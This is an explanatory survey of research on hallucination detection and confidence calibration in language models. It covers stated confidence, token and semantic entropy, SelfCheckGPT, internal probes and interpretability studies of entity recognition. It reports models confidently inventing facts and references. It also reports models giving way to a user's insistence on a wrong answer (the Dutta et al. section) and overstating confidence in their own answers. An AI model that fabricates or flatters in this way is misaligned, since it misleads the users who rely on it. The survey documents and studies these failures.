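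Mason and Anand explain the inversion by arguing that text alone can't reveal whether an answer is grounded. They imagine a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model would give the conclusion in a world where the study exists and abstain in a world where it doesn't. A model that sees only the question responds identically in both worlds, so it can't give the right response more than half its probability in both. This is correct for one fixed model placed in both worlds. But a model trained in the world where the study exists may have been trained on text about it, and its weights would then differ from those of a model trained in the other world. The proof doesn't rule out that a model's stated confidence reflects such a difference.

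They recommend a measure based on token probabilities instead. The entropy of the distribution at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v^{(t)} \log p_v^{(t)}$$

where $v$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Using natural logarithms, it is about 0.06 if one token has 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if two tokens have 50% each. Across the four models, entropy separated questions with and without answers at an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for the length of the response. When Mason and Anand used entropy to choose 30% of responses for checking, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 90.2%. Choosing by length got it to 87.6%, so most of the gain came from checking at all.

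Entropy failed on references, where the model produced a made-up "Smith et al., 2024" more fluently than a real one. It also can't distinguish a confident "I don't know" from a confident fact. The paper's captions are inconsistent, with one describing fabrications as high in entropy and another as lower. Mason and Anand point out that early commercial interfaces provided token probabilities but that current leading models usually provide only text.

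Other results for one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vary greatly with the questions asked. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the AUROC of the model's stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning was 0.564 on ordinary trivia but 0.161 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The TruthfulQA figure may rest on only a few errors because, judging by the paper's table, the graders accepted nearly all of the answers. The trivia result is slightly better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the model being generally more confident when it is wrong.

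### Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) is an independent audit of Apple's small language model, which has about 3 billion weights and which developers can build into apps that run on a user's own device. On 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and 67.9% of its answers were both confident and wrong. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance, so the small variations in confidence didn't help to find the errors.

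The model's calibration error was about 70 percentage points. A developer could remove nearly all of it by replacing every "99%" with "29%", roughly the model's accuracy. But as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a constant figure doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a user would learn to distrust the model in general without knowing which town to look up.

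Pandey and colleagues also wrote 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. Asking which town a living person died in would be another example. The model invented a confident answer to 76 of the questions (69.1%) and abstained on the rest. It declined only one of 150 answerable control questions (0.7%). Its refusals were therefore almost always justified, but it usually answered even when the question made no sense.

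They put the same questions to three small open models:

| | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Factual answers that were confident and wrong | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| False premises answered confidently | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |

All four models were close to chance on the first measure, and none came near the 0.28 to 0.36 that Mason and Anand reported. The models differed far more in the last row. Ministral's percentages were useless on ordinary questions, yet it seldom gave a confident answer to a question with a false premise. "Confident" here means a stated confidence of at least 80%, so some of the difference may come from models answering with lower confidence rather than refusing to answer.

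The comparison with the other models is less certain than the results for Apple's own model because the other models ran on remote servers. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version of Apple's model they tested, and an update may since have changed it. Apple's interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so they couldn't check whether those would have worked better, but repeating each question helped considerably.

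*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that token entropy separates right from wrong answers substantially better than this stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activations do carry well-calibrated information about accuracy, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that determines the confidence the model states.

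### Larger models and better questions

Stated confidence can be useful in larger models. In 2025 Damani and colleagues improved its calibration by rewarding it during training, and in July 2026 ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found that some commercial models already did well. They gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a percentage. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

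$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser's 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, scored 0.367.

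A model that is usually right can easily beat the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 83% every time. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that its percentages did distinguish between better and worse answers. Opus 4.6 used the whole range of percentages, and its answers were right more often when it stated a higher percentage.

Part of this success comes from the mix of questions. A quarter of them are unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. The better models usually stated 25% confidence on these, which they could do from the wording alone. But asking where an obscure researcher died takes the same wording as asking where Turing died, so the model has to judge from the name. The closest category in *ConfidenceBench* is exact recall, which includes questions like "What is the fifth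 word of this *Harry Potter* chapter?" Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on those.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. The percentage a model gives is therefore likely to be too high on obscure questions, where a user most needs it. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates.

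*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is generally more informative when they give it after answering rather than before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.500 before answering to 0.791 after. The gains for factual recall were modest, perhaps because a short answer, such as the name of a town, gives the model much less to check than a worked solution does.

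Models also state more confidence in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the same answers presented as the assistant's and as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when presented as the assistant's. So asking in the same conversation tends to produce too much reassurance, and a lawyer did this when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had cited was real. Pasting the answer into a new conversation as one's own guess may lower the stated confidence, but in that study confidence was generally not much higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

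## Asking the same question many times

A user who doubts an answer can also ask the question again in a new conversation and see whether the same answer comes back. Suppose a model gives 94% of its probability to answers that mean Wilmslow. If the user asks ten times, there is about an 88% chance that at least nine answers will name Wilmslow. If the most likely town for an obscure researcher has a probability of only 15%, ten answers will usually name several towns. This test needs only the text of the answers, so it also works when a company doesn't show token probabilities.

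### Authors of invented papers

An early test of the idea used references to computer science papers. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five existing works on each of 200 topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They wanted to know whether each title came from the training text, but they couldn't see that text, so they searched for the exact title on Bing and counted it as invented if nothing came up. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%.

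They questioned each model about titles it had generated in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the work existed and took the share of "yes" replies. In the indirect method, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who had written it, and had the same model estimate how much its answers overlapped. They took the indirect method from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses can easily both say "yes" when asked if the suspect had a gun, but they are unlikely to make up the same description of it.

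For GPT-4, asking about authors separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.878, and the best yes-or-no question did about as well, at 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model, but neither method was much use on the smaller models.

Some invented titles passed the test. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the invented title was enough to suggest their names. Real titles can also fail, because a model may have learnt that a paper exists without learning who wrote it. The experiments cost $412, and Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

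### SelfCheckGPT

Two months earlier, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had applied the same idea to whole passages. They used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found 27% of them accurate. For each article, they sampled 20 more articles on the same subject at a temperature of 1.

In the most successful version, ChatGPT answered whether each of the 20 samples supported the sentence being checked. A "yes" counted as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score was the average. If a sentence stated that someone died in Lund and five of the 20 samples supported that, the sentence would score 0.75.

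The scores for whole articles had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Checking an article of about eight sentences required 20 extra articles and about 160 comparisons, but using only four samples gave a correlation almost as high, 0.76. When the researchers replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86.

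Another version uses much less computation because it only counts words. It scores a sentence by whichever of its words is rarest across the samples, so "Lund" would look suspicious if no other article mentioned it. It reached 0.65. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a later refinement that counts words with nearly the same meaning together.

### How semantic entropy works

Answers can differ in wording but agree on the fact, as "Wilmslow" and "He died at his home in Wilmslow" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a method in *Nature* that groups answers by meaning before it measures how much they vary. It has four steps:

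1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1. The researchers also took one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they treated as the model's real answer and marked right or wrong.
2. Group the ten answers. Another model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other. A new answer is compared only with the first member of each group.
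3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The probability of an answer comes from its token probabilities, with an adjustment so that long answers don't count as less likely just because they are long. The group totals are then rescaled to sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If $P(C_i \mid x)$ is the probability of group $C_i$ for question $x$, the *semantic entropy* is

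$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

A tester who can't see token probabilities can use each group's share of the ten answers instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version worked about as well, and it is easy to do by hand.

Suppose a model answers ten times that Turing died in Wilmslow, in whatever words. There is one group with a share of 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, the semantic entropy is 0. Now suppose the question is about an obscure botanist, and the model names Stockholm four times, Uppsala three times, Lund twice and Gothenburg once. Then

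$$\text{SE} = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Ten different towns would give the maximum for ten answers, about 2.30 nats.

The grouping can make a model look less certain than it is. "Wilmslow" entails "Cheshire", but "Cheshire" doesn't entail "Wilmslow", so the two would form separate groups. Seven answers of "Wilmslow" and three of "Cheshire" would give 0.61 nats, although the answers don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar problem with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

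### Results on short answers and biographies

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They took 400 questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (primary-school maths problems). They withheld the answer passages that come with some datasets so that the models would make more mistakes.

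| Signal | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Variation in the meaning of ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer, after seeing its other answers and some worked examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Variation in wording, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

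Grouping by meaning accounts for the difference of 0.10 between the first and third rows. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on all model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy might be smaller for the much larger models in use today.

A biography makes many claims, and a second sample may leave some of them out, so Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. For a claim such as "She died in Lund", a model would write six questions that the claim might answer, including "Where did she die?" GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the discrete semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged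 it over the six questions. If most of the new answers were something like "unknown", they set the entropy to its maximum.

This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). But if a user discarded the fifth of claims that each method rated least reliable, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). The test included only 45 false claims, so such a small difference means little. Errors came mainly from the question-writing step, which sometimes produced questions that missed the point of a claim.

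### Excluded errors and costs

Semantic entropy is meant to detect only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with something irrelevant, such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, one model they describe sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. The term excludes errors learnt from bad training data, systematic mistakes in reasoning, and falsehoods that training has rewarded. A model that had learnt the false legend that Houdini died in his water tank would repeat it ten times out of ten, so the semantic entropy would be 0.

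Some invented answers aren't confabulations. If the model happens to be right about the botanist, its answer is invented but isn't a confabulation. An invented answer can also be stable, as GPT-2 XL's was for the nonexistent Serok Nuvrome. *HACK* (2025) reports that wrong answers with low semantic entropy became even more common in Mistral models when the temperature fell from 1 to 0.5.

Because the AUROC of 0.790 counts all wrong answers, including the excluded kinds, Farquhar and colleagues regard it as a lower limit on how well the method detects confabulations. They also take it as a sign that confabulations made up a large part of the errors. That second inference is reasonable for the models they tested, but it doesn't follow for newer ones, whose remaining errors may be of a different kind.

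The method needs ten answers instead of the usual one. Grouping them takes 18 entailment judgements if the answers all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. Checking each one-paragraph biography took nearly 130 new answers, because it contained about seven claims and each claim needed 18.

Several researchers have tried to reduce the amount of sampling this requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes sampling only until the entropy estimate is precise enough, which can mean fewer samples for easy questions. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations, without resampling.

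Even ten samples tend to understate the entropy. In the botanist example, only one of the ten answers named a town that no other answer named, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that an eleventh answer would name a new town is 1 in 10. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared small samples with estimates from 100 answers and proposed a correction for the meanings that small samples miss. *SENECA* (2026) offers another correction, based on the missing mass, which is the probability that a new answer would have a meaning not yet seen. If all ten answers agree, though, no meaning appears exactly once, and a Good-Turing correction adds nothing.

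### Tests on newer models

In September 2026, researchers at the bank BNY reported much weaker results for a recent model. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on seven datasets, including finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience. They compared standard semantic entropy with a version that measures how similar the answers are without sorting them into groups, and with a score based on token probabilities across all the samples. These are the AUROCs for GPT-5.4:

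| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long questions on regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
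| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance at detecting hallucinated answers on four of the seven datasets. The immediate cause is that the sampled answers often fell into a single group even when the model was wrong. This happened for 39% of the questions with hallucinated answers on AmbigQA and 99% on the financial summaries.

Part of the problem may be the way Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, rather than checking entailment. Two sentences that differ only in the name of a town can have very similar embeddings, whereas an entailment check should separate them. On the financial summaries, which were designed to contain easily confused names, graded similarity reached 0.750 using the same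 embeddings. This suggests that GPT-5.4's answers did differ but that the grouping hid the differences. The figures show that a substitute for the entailment check that needs less computation can ruin the method of Farquhar and colleagues. Because of that substitute and the small datasets, with 30 to 200 questions each, they don't show that the method itself has fallen from 0.790 to near chance.

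In *The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Liu (2026) shows how much the method of grouping answers matters. Ten answers from a post-trained model formed a single group for 40% of the questions in TruthfulQA when Liu compared pairs of neighbouring words, but for 79% when Liu used embeddings. On the 40%, sampling-based methods had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because they give every question with a single group the same score. Token entropy reached 0.603 on the same questions.

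Liu also compared the post-trained model with its base model on 200 questions, using longer answers. The post-trained model gave ten answers with the same meaning on 33.5% of the questions, while the base model did so on none. Post-training pushes token probabilities towards 0 and 1, so it makes sense that it also makes sampled answers less varied. Since TruthfulQA is about popular misconceptions, which models tend to repeat, the percentage could be lower for questions about obscure people.

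*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, ran 16 detectors, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, on 17 datasets with models from the Llama and Qwen families. No detector worked everywhere, and how well each one did depended on both the task and the model. Access to a model's internal activations raised the best scores but didn't reliably improve results. Gathering the evidence a detector needs, such as extra samples, often took most of the computation.

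### True or false, ten times over

Commercial chatbots still sometimes contradict themselves when given the same prompt again. HealthDay (2026) reported in March on a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true, using the same prompt ten times per claim. According to the lead researcher, Mesut Cicek of Washington State University, ChatGPT judged several claims true five times and false five times.

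ChatGPT's verdicts were correct about 80% of the time. The researchers adjusted this to 60% to account for guessing, since a coin toss would score 50%. HealthDay compared the adjusted score to a low D at school, but doesn't state which version of ChatGPT the researchers used.

A user who asked only once about one of the evenly split claims would not have known that the model gave the opposite verdict half the time. Repeating the question would have revealed this. But agreement between true-or-false verdicts is weaker evidence than agreement on a town, because two random verdicts match half the time. A model that generally tends to say "true" could also give the same verdict ten times without having learnt anything about the claim.

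### Wording and pressure

Repeating one prompt can't show whether a different prompt would produce a different answer. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, cite studies from 2020 and 2021 in which a prompt's wording affected which facts a model produced. A model might therefore give varying answers when asked where someone died in one wording, but recall the place reliably in another. Saynova and colleagues guarded against this by using several wordings.

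Dutta and colleagues studied what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. From 1,500 factual questions, they kept those that each model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then suggested a plausible wrong answer in up to four messages, as someone might insist that Turing died in Macclesfield. The messages contradicted the model, asserted the wrong answer confidently, repeated it and finally appealed to an authority. Once the model accepted the wrong answer, the researchers asked the question again, both in the same conversation and in a new one. They ran the models in the table at a temperature of 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes in their answers.

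| Model | Facts tested | Accepted the wrong answer | Then correct in the same conversation | Then correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |

After being pressured to accept a wrong answer, Llama 3.2 3B seldom gave the right one again in the same conversation, but it usually did in a new one. The pressure hadn't changed its weights, so the fact was still stored in them. Models could also abstain or hedge instead of repeating the wrong answer. In a separate run with several models, 68 of 126 replies given with the full conversation were correct, 36 abstained or hedged, and 20 endorsed the wrong answer. Qwen 3.5 9B and the DeepSeek model in the table mostly returned to the right answer as soon as the researchers asked again. Asking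 "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is therefore a poor substitute for a fresh sample, since the reply also depends on everything said before.

The final question was worded differently in the two kinds of conversation, which could explain some of the gap in accuracy. In a follow-up that used the same wording for both, Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation and 41 of 46 without it. The researchers found no clear effect in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they retested. Starting again also did not generally help six larger models they tested through online services.

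The results also depended on how the user applied the pressure. Dutta and colleagues wrote twelve other single messages disputing an answer and compared them with their standard contradiction. On average, three small models accepted the wrong answer 13 to 29 percentage points less often after these messages than after the standard one. A single figure for how easily a model gives way therefore partly reflects which message the tester used.

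They also tried a consistency test as a remedy. Whenever a model changed its answer, a program asked the question in two wordings in new conversations, without the user's messages. The program returned the answer if the two agreed and abstained otherwise. In two small models, this reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on another 200 questions, where the user's correction was right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to 0, because the new conversations left out the user's correction as well as the pressure.

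## Looking inside the model for signs of recognition

Repeating a question tests only a model's output. Researchers with access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, can also check whether it recognises the person in a question before it answers. GPT-3 seemed able to distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones to some extent, but its users could see only its replies.

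### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, when a user asks about a famous athlete or one who doesn't exist. The researchers used a second network to break the model's activations into features, such as one for a particular person or for the mention of a sport. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced its answer.

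When the researchers gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. They explain the difference as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely. This happens by default, whatever the question.
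2. The name "Michael Batkin" activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. These also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features have more influence, so the reply begins with "I apologize".
4. If the name is "Michael Jordan", features for the basketball player activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

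On this account, Haiku declines to answer unless something in the question is familiar enough to switch the refusal off. It doesn't first look for the fact and fail to find it.

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

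Recognising a name can also stop a model from refusing when it should. Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers. But when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy didn't write.

Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy too, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It apparently recognised Karpathy's name but had not learnt which papers he wrote. If the same is true of places of death, the model is more likely to invent one for a fairly well-known researcher than for someone whose name it has never encountered.

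### Yellow Submarine and Turquoise Submarine

The Anthropic study built on earlier experiments with open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They accept that this misclassifies some entities, because a model can guess a fact correctly or fail to recall the particular facts they asked for.

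To find signs of recognition, they used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active units, called latents, chosen from a much larger set. Each latent corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space. The researchers measured how often each latent was active on the last token of a known name and of an unknown one, and took the difference:

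$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A latent that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find latents that worked for all kinds of entity, the researchers ranked each latent by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. The best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "Yellow Submarine", and its counterpart for unknown entities was active on "Turquoise Submarine", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The latents for unknown entities were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

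The researchers then changed the activations while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities. If $x$ is the activation at some token, $d$ the direction of the latent and $\alpha$ the strength of the change, the new activation is

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Adding the direction for unknown entities made the model decline nearly every question. Adding the one for known entities reduced refusals only slightly, but altering the model's weights so that it could no longer use the unknown-entity direction reduced them sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As in the Anthropic study, the changes were large, about twice the size of the activations.

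These directions came from autoencoders trained on the base model, but they affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that the model learned to tell known names from unknown ones in pretraining and learned to use this distinction in post-training. They also found a possible link between these directions and recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy information about the entity to the position where the answer will appear. These heads paid less attention to unknown names, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known ones.

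Whether a model recognizes a name is still only a rough guide to whether its answer is right. In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that separated right answers from wrong ones when an older Gemma model gave an answer. The best one had an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

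### Training a probe

A *probe* starts from labelled examples. To build one for the question "Where did this person die?", a researcher would

1. ask the model about several thousand people and record its activations at a chosen layer and token of each answer;
2. check each answer against a reliable source and label it right or wrong;
3. train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the model;
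4. test the classifier on people who weren't in the training examples, and preferably on other kinds of question too.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe learns a weight for each number in the list, written $w$, and a constant $b$. It then computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe had learnt the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −0.5. The sum would be 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the answer is wrong. A real probe uses thousands of activations, but the calculation takes so little computation that it can run while the model writes. Semantic entropy requires the model to generate about ten extra answers.

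Azaria and Mitchell published an influential early version in 2023. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how they had OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, process 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. One false statement was "Alan Turing invented the power loom." They trained their probe, a small neural network, on five of the topics, and it then classified statements on the sixth as true or false with fairly high accuracy.

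Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got accuracies from about 70% on chemical elements to 88% on cities. The results suggest that a model's activations differ when it processes true and false sentences. But the researchers supplied those sentences, so the results don't show whether activations also differ when the model invents a sentence of its own. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) used a similar design, pairing questions with either a correct or a hallucinated answer, and found the middle layers the most useful for telling the two apart.

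Later researchers turned to answers that the models had generated. An important question was which token to read. In "He was born in 2002", the first tokens reveal little about whether the year is right, and even within "2002" the error may lie only in the last two digits. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) examines this question, and later papers cite it for finding that the signal is concentrated in a few informative tokens.

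### Invented names in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used that finding to check long answers as a model writes them. Their probes score every token, and a name, date or citation gets the highest score among its tokens. If the two fragments of "Wilmslow" scored 0.1 and 0.3, the whole name would score 0.3.

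For training data, the researchers had models write detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and published works. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In another test, the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

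The researchers counted answers labeled "insufficient information" as hallucinated. If a model correctly recalled where a minor botanist died but Claude couldn't find the source, the answer would be mislabeled. Such errors could teach a probe to flag obscure facts whether or not they are true.

They trained a linear probe and a second version that also makes small adjustments, known as LoRA, to the model's own weights. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

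| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had seen no examples from HealthBench or MATH during training, so they generalised to some unfamiliar material. The result for MATH is surprising because the researchers had trained them to detect invented names and similar details, which are rare in mathematical solutions. The probes' advantage over other methods was less consistent in Llama 3.1 8B, where token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics.

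Probes trained only on short trivia answers transferred poorly to long answers, where they stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind however many trivia questions the researchers added. Probes trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on trivia.

An AUROC of 0.90 still means many mistakes. At a threshold where the LoRA probe wrongly flags 10% of the genuine entities in LongFact answers, it catches 72% of the hallucinated ones. In a long biography with 80 genuine names and dates and 20 hallucinated ones, it would flag about 8 of the genuine ones and 14 of the hallucinated ones. In another test, the system stopped and output "I don't know" when a probe score passed a threshold. Without this check, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The check raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully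 also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

Obeso and colleagues also acknowledge that many errors link real things in the wrong way. "She died in Stockholm" can be false even though the woman and the city are both real. Claude could label a whole phrase as wrong in such cases, but the method is better suited to detecting a nonexistent journal than a wrong town.

A probe can also work on text that another model wrote. The researchers ran each model's answers through four other models and applied the probes trained on those models. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for a model's own answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different task, checking answers against a supplied document.

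This transfer means a user could check a closed model's answer with an open one. But the probes can reveal at most how well the answer fits what the second model learnt, because that model's activations can't contain a record of whether the first one recalled a town or made it up. Consistent with this, all the probes did worse on answers from larger models, possibly because those answers contained true facts that the smaller models had never learnt.

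### What a probe detects

Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that Azaria and Mitchell's method had found a representation of truth. They negated the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that detected truth should give opposite results for a statement and its negation. But five of six probes trained on the original kinds of statement did worse than chance on the negated ones. Their accuracy on negated scientific facts was between 37% and 41%.

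They then trained new probes on all the original statements and on negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy on negated facts rose to only 53–60%, although the probes' training data included the positive version of every test statement.

Levinstein and Herrmann explain that a probe learns whatever separates the examples it was given. In the original data, that could be truth, but it could equally be "true and contains no negation", "true or asserted in textbooks" or "commonly believed". A probe that detected common beliefs would wrongly rate the Houdini legend as true. Better data can rule out some of these alternatives, but researchers can label only statements whose truth they can settle, and people need a probe for the statements they can't settle. Even Azaria and Mitchell's careful dataset counted it as a fact that humans have five senses.

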